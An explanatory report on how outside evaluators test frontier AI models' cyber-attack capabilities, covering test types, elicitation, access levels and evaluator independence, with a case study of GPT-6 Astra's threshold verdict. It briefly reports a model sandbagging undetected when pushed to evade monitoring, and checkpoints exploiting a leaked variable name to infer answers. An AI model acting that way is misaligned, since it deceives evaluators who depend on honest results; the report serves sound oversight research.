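# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models' cyber capabilities: independence, reproducibility and comparability across developers

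## Cyber capability claims and who checks them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test how well each new model can find security flaws in software and write code that takes advantage of them (*exploits*). They report the results in a *system card*, a document they publish with the model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Outside organisations, called *third-party evaluators*, run their own tests on some of these models, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off.

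### What a developer claims

A cyber capability claim usually consists of test results, such as the share of hacking exercises the model solved, and a verdict on whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*. This is a level of ability, defined in the developer's own safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards. The top cyber level in OpenAI's framework is called Critical. Under the wording in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A hardened system is one that its defenders have patched and configured to resist attack.

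OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presents its tests and its verdict close together. It has separate headings for the tests that informed the Critical assessment and for "additional informational assessments", along with sections on safeguards and the threats OpenAI considers. The verdict takes one sentence. As quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI "determined" that both models in the release meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave a vaguer verdict on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026, writing only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

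*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It also notes that words like "significant" require developers to use judgment. Thresholds also differ between companies. As of January 2026, Meta's first cyber threshold was the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Google DeepMind's was "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", where *uplift* means the help that a model gives to a human attacker. A crossed threshold on one developer's card may therefore mean something quite different from a crossed threshold on another's.

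The verdict determines who gets the model and with which safeguards, so an error can put a dangerous tool into general circulation or take a useful one away from defenders. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical, it planned to open the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI encrypted the saved model and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests and acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate vulnerability research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

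The company that makes this judgment also sells the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which a developer competes on speed and market position while also deciding when its own system is too risky to release. In cyber, a developer can benefit from a low result, which avoids delay, or from a high one, which advertises the model to security teams. On its page for *GPT-6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained for security work, OpenAI calls the model "a major leap in security research". A reader who has only the card cannot tell which incentive, if either, affected the result, and this is the basic reason to have someone else run a test.

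### Four kinds of test

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* recounts that the earliest cyber tests of language models were multiple-choice quizzes. These measured what a model knew about hacking, and evaluators have since moved towards testing what it can do. Four kinds of these newer tests matter here, ranging from the most artificial to the most realistic.

A *capture-the-flag task* (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise like those used in security competitions. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model solves the task by retrieving it. For example, a toy web shop might have a coding mistake in its login page and a file on its server that holds the flag. The model can read the file only if it gets past the login. Scoring is easy because the submitted string either matches the flag or does not. The Frontier Model Forum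 points out two weaknesses: the task gives the model an exact target, which real attackers often lack, and the model's training data may have included published solutions.

*Exploit development from known flaws* tests models on real software, using flaws that someone has already found. Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an *N-day*, and a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about a *zero-day*. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark, the evaluator gives the model a specific flaw to exploit on a remote machine, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) explains. CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw in a real codebase, which is easier than turning the flaw into a working attack.

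A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which a model must chain many steps to complete an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with an older range, The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company. AISI gave Zero Energy stronger defences and planted no route in, so the model had to find one AISI had not intended. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

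The *search for unknown flaws in real software* uses no simulation. An expert points the model at a product that people use and checks whether it finds a zero-day. When Irregular, a private security firm, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used systems. Infobae reports that one of them let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without holding any permissions. Such a finding is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test, but it is awkward to use as a measurement. An expert has to confirm each flaw because there is no answer key, and once the maintainers publish a fix, a later model may reproduce the flaw from published information instead of discovering it.

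These kinds can overlap. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, includes real zero-days among its tasks, and the systems under test found another that was not part of the benchmark. When OpenAI tested Astra on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the model also used two previously unknown ones.

All four kinds mostly measure a model working alone. That suits thresholds about autonomous attacks, but many frameworks also have a threshold for how much a model helps a person with little expertise. The direct test of that is a controlled trial in which some people have the model's help and others do not. On Zero Energy, for example, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

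### Who runs the tests

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is the private firm mentioned most often in this field. It tests frontier models in controlled simulations using a proprietary set of tasks, and scores task difficulty with its own system, SOLVE. Irregular says its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Two government institutes do similar work. AISI, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It negotiates access to models before release and also tests them afterwards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has the corresponding role. Brundage and colleagues say the two institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written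 before the name change, AISI judged the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Researchers, many of them academics, write public benchmarks and release the tasks for anyone to use. Cybench and NYU CTF Bench are collections of CTFs, and CyberGym is another public benchmark. A developer can download the tasks and run them itself, so the researchers who wrote them often have no part in the result that ends up in a system card.

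Research groups that compile results rely partly on testing done by others. Epoch AI, the best known, combines scores from many benchmarks, including some it runs itself, to place models from different developers on a common scale. Its conclusions depend on the methods used to produce those scores.

### Inside a test run

Evaluation results can differ depending on which version of a model is tested. The developer gives the evaluator a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one later released to the public. The same checkpoint can also behave differently depending on its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of this, although it concerns biology rather than cyber. SecureBio received variants of the same checkpoint with safeguards ranging from full protection to almost none. An early variant rarely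 refused one class of dangerous request. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Readers need to know which variant produced a score from that test in order to interpret it.

A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator runs it in a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cyber work, describes its harness in detail. The team ran its tests through a named version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with no step limit and up to four hours for the agent's work. It also chose a representative subset of 200 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, because running them all at every stage of development took too many resources. The harness, the limits on steps and time, and the choice of tasks can each change a model's score.

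*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and compute. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI's description of its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better harness or more compute might well have raised them. But if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, the score is too high, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

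The *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, is part of elicitation. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. On Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Stopping every run at 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of them before they finished.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Evaluators often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its expected score is 10% with one attempt per task and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten.

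The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A few lines of code are enough to grade a CTF. For open-ended answers, AISI has used a language model that follows a marking scheme written by experts, and has checked the model's marks against human ones.

Two further problems concern the tasks. *Contamination* occurs when a model has seen a test's tasks or solutions in training, which lets it recall answers it could not have worked out. After Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new set of tasks from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. *Saturation* occurs when top models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. A perfect score raises this problem even without contamination. New tests can saturate very quickly. AISI spent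 five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

### Independence, reproducibility and comparability

Independence, reproducibility and comparability determine how much weight an outsider can put on a cyber result. An evaluation is *independent* to the degree that the developer does not influence what is tested, found and published. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an assessment relies on non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published.

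An evaluation is *reproducible* if another team following the same procedure can obtain the same result within stated error. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that an evaluation's design, scoring and difficulty should be clear and, ideally, open to inspection by the wider community. However, tasks that anyone can inspect can also end up in the next model's training data.

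Two scores are *comparable* when the difference between them reflects the models and not how each was tested. The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers have no standard elicitation method, which makes their results hard to compare. The problem arises even within one company. OpenAI warns that safety benchmark scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new scores.

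A result from a respected outside evaluator can lack independence, reproducibility or comparability, though people tend to assume it has all three. As a hypothetical example, suppose two models from rival companies, Alder and Birch, are tested on 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

Suppose first that a government laboratory tests Alder at its own expense, on tasks it wrote, and publishes the result without asking anyone's permission. Alder solves 80 of them. The result is independent, but no other team could reproduce it, because the laboratory's experts changed the prompts by hand during testing and kept no full record. It also can't be compared with the only score for Birch, which comes from a different and easier set of tasks.

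Or suppose Alder's developer runs the test itself, on public tasks of its own choosing. It publishes the harness, every setting and the spread over repeated runs, and keeps the checkpoint available. Any competent team can repeat the test and will get a score of 80, plus or minus three. The result is reproducible, but nobody outside the company had any say in what it tested or reported. Birch's developer allowed one attempt per task where Alder had ten, so a reader can learn very little from Birch's lower score.

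In another hypothetical case, both developers hire the same private firm. The developers approve the task list and can strike findings from the report. The firm runs both models in the same week with the same tasks, harness, budget and grader, and repeats the runs often enough to rule out luck. Alder solves 80 tasks and Birch solves 60, and the gap reflects a difference between the models. But the result isn't independent, because the developers controlled what the firm could test and publish. No one can reproduce it either, because the tasks are secret and both companies have since deleted the checkpoints.

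## What an outside test can and cannot confirm

When a system card mentions outside testing, the evaluator may have rerun one of the developer's tests, run a different test, or supplied expertise the developer lacked. Each of these supports different conclusions. The weight of a result also depends on whether the model succeeded or failed, and on how much access the developer gave the evaluator.

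### What outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls these jobs confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In *confirmation*, the assessor examines the developer's own work. The most direct way is to rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring. Reruns take time and computing power, so assessors usually pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum admits is often hard to arrange. An assessor can also review the developer's documents to check whether the test measures the right thing (real offensive skill, for example, and not just puzzle-solving) or whether the developer's verdict follows from the results. Someone who only reads documents will miss a mistake in how the developer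 ran the test.

*Robustness* assessments test the developer's claim by a different method. The assessor uses its own tasks, or attacks the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. If two teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, the conclusion is less likely to result from a quirk of one method. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that outside methods vary in quality, and that few people both understand the risk and know how to elicit a model's capabilities.

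*Supplementation* means the developer brings in outside expertise or staff. For example, it might ask offensive security specialists whether a capability would matter in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes this work more as designing tests for the developer's internal use than as evaluating the developer's claims.

Most system-card sections about outside evaluators describe robustness assessments. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Irregular ran three of its own task sets. SecureBio did much the same for biology. Irregular's work was also partly supplementation, because OpenAI counts it among the expert assessments that informed its verdict. There is no sign of confirmation on the cyber side, since neither the card nor Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* mentions Irregular rerunning OpenAI's benchmarks or inspecting the exploits that OpenAI's experts obtained.

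Irregular's results cannot confirm OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench, but they support the same general picture using different tasks written by other people. Irregular found Astra stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three sets of tasks.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

One successful break-in is enough to confirm that a model can breach the system it was tested on, but even a hundred failures don't confirm that it can't. The evaluator may have given it poor tools, too little time or a bad prompt. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments.

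In an outside test, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a developer claims that its model is below a threshold, one valid success by an outsider can refute the claim, but no number of failures can prove it. If the developer claims that the model is above the threshold, a success supports the claim, while a failure is fairly weak evidence against it.

The argument rests on two premises, and both need qualification. One is that a single success is enough, which holds only if the model did what the evaluator meant to measure. On one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw and its patch, and the model failed to build a working exploit from them. It then exploited a different published flaw from memory to run arbitrary code. The benchmark's scoring rules give full credit for this. The run shows that Astra can exploit the software, but it is poor evidence that Astra can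 work from an unfamiliar flaw. ExploitGym guards against this problem by having a second AI system check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

A model's success can also be weak evidence of capability if the test environment leaks information about the answer. In a biology test that OpenAI is now retiring, each question had five candidate proteins, and the instructions did not reveal how many were correct. Some interim checkpoints inferred from a variable name in the environment that only one was correct, which an evaluator looking only at scores would not have noticed.

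Even a valid success shows only that a model can complete a task, not how often it will. Irregular reports that Astra solved nine of the ten multi-stage attack scenarios in its CyScenarioBench at least once, but with an average success rate of 59%. An attacker who can retry in private may care mostly about whether the model can succeed at all. The average matters more to an attacker who gets a single chance before the target's defenders notice.

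The other premise is that failures show a model lacks a capability if the elicitation was strong enough. This depends partly on the number of attempts. The model in the earlier pass@k example, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that the capability is absent. It would fail thirty times in a row only about 4% of the time, so thirty straight failures make a success rate of 10% or more hard to believe.

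But this calculation accounts only for bad luck. If the harness lacks a tool that the model needs, every attempt fails for the same reason, and a thousand more would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. To rule that out, the evaluator has to change the setup as well as repeat the test. There is no obvious point at which to stop, because someone might always find a better prompt or harness. For this reason, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound and gives the same warning about its outside partners' tests. Further training, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out behaviour that neither group saw.

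A model can also fail because of a problem with the task. OpenAI replaced one of its tests of AI research skill after finding that some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions. Tests on real products are especially prone to this because, unless someone has planted a flaw, the evaluator may not know whether the product has one that anybody could find and exploit in the time allowed.

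A run of failures can show, at most, that one version of a model did not solve a given set of tasks with the tools and budget it had. Even that conclusion is weaker if the model can underperform on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

### How access determines the strength of a test

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. They define a *false negative* as missing a dangerous capability that exists, and a *false positive* as overestimating what the model can do. Deeper access reduces false negatives because it gives the evaluator more ways to elicit a capability. More time and resources help reduce false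 positives because the evaluator can rerun a surprising result and learn enough about the model to interpret it.

The paper then sets out three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs and reasoning traces; try several checkpoints, including one without training to refuse harmful requests; switch safety filters on and off | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools it will have, brief statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
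| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind each word it produces; see how the safety filters respond | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods, and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter the model's internal states; inspect the safety filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

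The levels describe possible access, and many evaluators get less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Several of these items affect how much weight a model's failure in a cyber test deserves. The checkpoint matters because developers often keep training a model while outsiders are testing it. If the released version is stronger, the earlier version's failure offers little reassurance. Longer evaluations leave more time for such changes. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have more time, but they acknowledge that a model may change significantly over 20 business days.

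Safeguards can lower a model's test score because an automatic grader may record a refusal as a wrong answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63.33% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse, usually called *helpful-only*, removes most of this uncertainty. Testing with safeguards on is still useful, but it measures what an ordinary user could get from the model rather than what the model can do.

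Charnock and colleagues say that reasoning traces help evaluators separate refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on a model's ability. The final output may show only that the model did not retrieve the flag, while the trace might show that it declined to try, misread the instructions, or had nearly finished when its budget ran out.

A short deadline limits the quality of testing as well as the number of attempts. An evaluator with a week can usually run its existing tests, but it will struggle to build a harness suited to the new model or to fix and repeat runs that broke for technical reasons. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for the lack of time. For instance, seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its words gives the evaluator more information from each run, so it needs fewer runs.

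The taxonomy has no separate heading for computing budget, though the budget can determine the result of a cyber evaluation. When OpenAI asked Astra to compromise a browser, the first working exploit took 29 hours. If the experts had stopped the run after a day, they would have recorded a failure. A private evaluator paying for its own computing power may have to set such a limit, and readers need to know what it was.

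The access levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet measured their effect on cyber results. Charnock and colleagues based them on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not run the same tests at two levels to see how many capabilities the lower one missed. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from openly available models, and according to the paper, no outside evaluator has tried full white-box access on a closed one. More access seems very likely to reduce false negatives, but nobody knows by how much.

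### The security cost of wider access

A failure is most informative when testers have a helpful-only version of the model with its filters off. Sharing that version of a strong cyber model is risky because it is close to what an attacker would want to steal.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, who work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). They held three workshops, and 39 experts contributed to the project, which Google supported. The resulting matrix sets types of access against types of harm, such as theft of the model, tampering, and leaks of sensitive findings, and rates most combinations high, medium or low.

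Permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous type of access, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards and helping someone cause real-world harm. Sending prompts to the model and seeing the developer's test results were rated the least risky overall, but neither was safe. Someone who can send enough prompts can use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Test results received a high rating for accidental exposure, which makes sense in cyber, where an evaluator's files may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

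Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA model as an example of what can go wrong. In 2023 the company shared it with approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues raise the less obvious problem that an evaluator working for several developers could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. This applies to Irregular, whose clients compete with each other.

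Both papers argue that developers can manage these risks and still give access. The evaluator can use the model through a controlled connection, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and contracts can require the evaluator to report dangerous findings within a set time. Charnock and colleagues also say that AL2 is already feasible for developers. The RUSI ratings give some reason for caution, because AL2 includes further training of the model, which falls under the riskiest heading in the matrix. But Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative. The ratings rest on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and some of the threats are still theoretical.

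Security measures can also weaken the test. After concluding in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to recommend security controls to its outside testers. Cutting off the internet is an obvious precaution with such a model, and Irregular ran its tests without internet access. But an attacker would have access to online documentation and tools, so a model that fails in isolation might still succeed with a connection.

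### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met its Critical cyber threshold, citing its own benchmark results and tests led by its own experts. Irregular's results, published in the system card two days later, agree with part of OpenAI's case and seem at first to conflict with the rest.

Under the definition quoted earlier, a model can meet the threshold by building working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of what the verdict means covers only the first route and loosens it to "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", omitting the severity levels and the word "critical".

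OpenAI's main evidence comes from long tests in which its experts had Astra attack widely used, hardened software. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit that escaped the *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The build it had attacked turned out to lack some of the released product's protections, so the experts asked it to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

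Irregular reached a more limited conclusion. Its tests included FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top difficulty tier, Elite, and the capabilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The outside evidence is strongest on the part of the definition about finding unknown flaws and turning them into working exploits. Irregular saw Astra do this several times, which supports OpenAI's account. In the then-latest release of a widely used open-source database, Astra found a flaw that let it run its own code on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them as well.

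The word "many" also has fair support. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, and Irregular says it could consistently exploit serious flaws "across a range of targets". But Irregular does not say how many different products those 86 challenges covered, so they can't be counted as 86 separate systems. The flaws it describes range widely in seriousness, from one that lets an attacker alter text messages to one that lets an attacker run code on a database server. That loosely fits "all severity levels", although Irregular did not set out to test each level.

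The outside evidence does not extend to hardened systems. Irregular also saw Astra run code through a flaw in a common browser, but with the sandbox disabled, and it notes that a complete attack would need a separate way out of the sandbox. OpenAI says its own experts saw Astra achieve that step, but OpenAI's account is the only evidence for it.

The number of targets also matters. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" long tests and describes successes on two targets, the browser and the operating system. It does not say whether Astra failed on any others. The two previously unknown V8 flaws that Astra used in a separate benchmark add little evidence, since V8 is only one component of a browser. OpenAI relied on its own interpretation to decide whether two hardened products amount to "many" and whether a browser counts as a "critical system".

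The evidence that Astra worked without human help also comes mostly from OpenAI. Irregular does not say in its report how much its staff intervened during runs. OpenAI set strict rules for its experts, but during the browser test they noticed that the build was missing protections and told Astra to continue with the official release. They gave it no technical help, so it seems reasonable to call the work autonomous. A strict reader could object that without them the run would have ended with an exploit for the less protected build.

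Outside tests also provide some evidence on the second way of meeting the threshold. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and complete a whole attack, and Astra did well on it, but Irregular does not describe the targets as hardened or the attack strategies as new. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range is stronger evidence, but no security staff were watching the simulated network, so it does not clearly prove that a model could do the same to a well-run company.

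Irregular's failures and OpenAI's successes are compatible, partly because their targets may differ. OpenAI calls its targets "hardened", while Irregular calls its own "fully hardened" without defining the term. A standard browser release has strong protections, but an Elite challenge could involve a much more difficult target. Both companies withhold product names to protect users, so an outsider cannot compare the targets.

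The conditions were different as well, as far as the two companies describe them.

| Condition | OpenAI's expert-led tests | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Web access | No public internet |
| Agents | Up to 64 subagents working on parts of the task | Not stated |
| Effort setting | "Ultra", in OpenAI's standard Codex harness | Not stated |
| Source code | Supplied | Not stated |
| Time to success | 29 hours plus 12 (browser); within 12 hours (operating system) | Not stated |

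Irregular's negative result is hard to interpret because its report omits the number of attempts, the token budget, the checkpoint and the state of the safeguards. OpenAI's system card also omits the last two for Irregular's tests, although it gives both for SecureBio's biology tests. The model produced many exploits, so filters probably did not block it entirely. But a small token budget alone might explain why it solved easier challenges and none of the hardest.

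Seven challenges is also a small number. If Astra had one attempt at each, with a 20% chance of success every time, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. If it had ten independent attempts at each, with the same chance of success per attempt, it would almost never fail all seven. It is unclear from the published result which of these situations is closer to the truth.

None of this shows that OpenAI is right about hardened targets. Irregular's result is some evidence against a broad reading of the claim, because a model that could reliably break into any hardened system would probably have solved at least one Elite challenge. The result fits well with a narrower reading, that Astra can defeat some hardened products given plenty of time, source code and many agents working at once. Whether the narrower reading meets the Critical definition depends mostly on how "many" in that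 definition is interpreted.

Confirmation, in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, would help more here than another set of outside tasks. An assessor could run OpenAI's browser exploit against the official release to see whether it works, without access to the model. The maintainers who received OpenAI's reports could do the same. The assessor would need the records of the whole 41-hour run to check that Astra built the exploit unaided, and a list of every target the experts tried, including any where the model failed, to judge whether "many" is accurate.

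## Independence of the evaluator from the developer

OpenAI and Irregular gave different accounts of how well Astra performs against hardened targets, and OpenAI is one of Irregular's clients. How much weight Irregular's account deserves depends partly on what that relationship involves. An evaluator can be independent of the developer in some respects but not others, and six questions help establish which: who pays, who can withdraw access, who chooses the tests, who runs them, who decides what to publish, and whether the evaluator sells the developer anything else.

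### Money, access and control

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It pays with money or subsidised use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire for the next model.

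An evaluator described as "independent" may still have been paid by the developer. The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had commissioned tests from organisations with "no financial/governance ties" to them (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). OpenAI said yes and listed several, including Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It added that it had paid private consultants "in some instances" but did not say which ones, so readers cannot tell whether every organisation listed met the survey's definition.

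Even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the model, and developers decide who gets it and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A developer can also limit a test by capping usage. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators had usage caps, though higher ones than ordinary customers had.

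Outside teams usually have the most freedom in choosing their tests. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outsiders use their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum says that such assessments can add "methodological independence", but a firm could provide that even if it earned all its income from one developer. Developers also try to influence what counts as a good test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how outsiders should design their evaluations. The advice may well be good, but OpenAI is an interested party because outsiders evaluate its models.

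Whoever runs a test keeps the records and decides when to stop and which failures to attribute to broken software and rerun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. OpenAI says it can avoid keeping evaluators' inputs and outputs if they ask, but that this is not always technically possible before a release. When it keeps them, it has a copy of the evaluator's private tasks.

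OpenAI has the most control over publication. Its assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the sample clauses it has released require them to get its written approval before publishing. One clause treats as confidential anything an assessor produces with an unreleased model or an unreleased version of a model already on sale. This would cover results from a helpful-only version. These clauses also make the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor who signed it could not show readers what it had agreed to. A clause from another agreement ends most confidentiality obligations after two years.

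OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among those published after review. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has the "final say" on what system cards contain, though it shows evaluators its summaries before release. Evaluators can publish without approval if they test the released model on their own. None of this shows that OpenAI has blocked an unwelcome finding. Irregular published its statement that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, even though that statement is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's verdict.

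Independence also depends on whether the evaluator has other business with the developer. US law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, since an auditor who has also advised a client may end up judging their own advice.

The table applies the six questions to four common arrangements. Contracts vary, so the entries describe only the usual position.

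| Question | Developer runs an evaluator's tests itself | Paid firm tests, developer summarises | Firm publishes its own report | Government institute with voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Often the developer | Government |
| Who can withdraw access? | Nobody outside has any | Developer | Developer, for unreleased models | Developer |
| Who chooses the tests? | Developer, from the evaluator's set | Firm, within an agreed scope | Firm, within an agreed scope | Institute, within the access it negotiates |
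| Who runs them? | Developer | Firm | Firm | Institute |
| Who decides what to publish? | Developer | Developer | Firm, often with the developer's approval | Institute, subject to its access terms |
| Does the evaluator sell the developer anything else? | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Normally not |

The government institute is the most independent of the developer, but the developer can still refuse to give it the next model. The institute also answers to a government, which may have its own reasons to prefer a particular finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Unlike a developer's summary, a firm's own report lets readers see the firm's wording and caveats. But if the developer approved the text, readers can't tell what it asked the firm to remove.

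### Irregular's owners, clients and other work

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. In September 2025 the company announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. CNBC put its value at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round at more than three times that value, though the round was not yet final on 23 September 2026. Irregular is still small, with roughly 45 staff according to the Indian Express and 50 according to a later statement by Nevo.

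Venture funding makes Irregular less dependent on any single client, so it could probably survive losing one. But its investors expect growth, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. The most useful figure for judging its dependence would be its revenue by client, which none of these reports gives. They name no AI developer among its investors, but a full check would also cover what else those investors own, since a venture fund can hold shares in both an evaluator and a developer.

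Irregular has worked under several of the arrangements in the table. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it had developed cyber challenges with "expert partners", but it did not name them, so readers of the card alone could not tell whom to ask about the tests. Irregular later identified itself as those partners and said it had designed, implemented and analysed the tests. According to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*, Anthropic itself used SOLVE, Irregular's difficulty scale, for Claude Opus 4.5. This is close to the arrangement in which a developer runs an evaluator's tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI summarised Irregular's results in its system card, and Irregular also published its own report.

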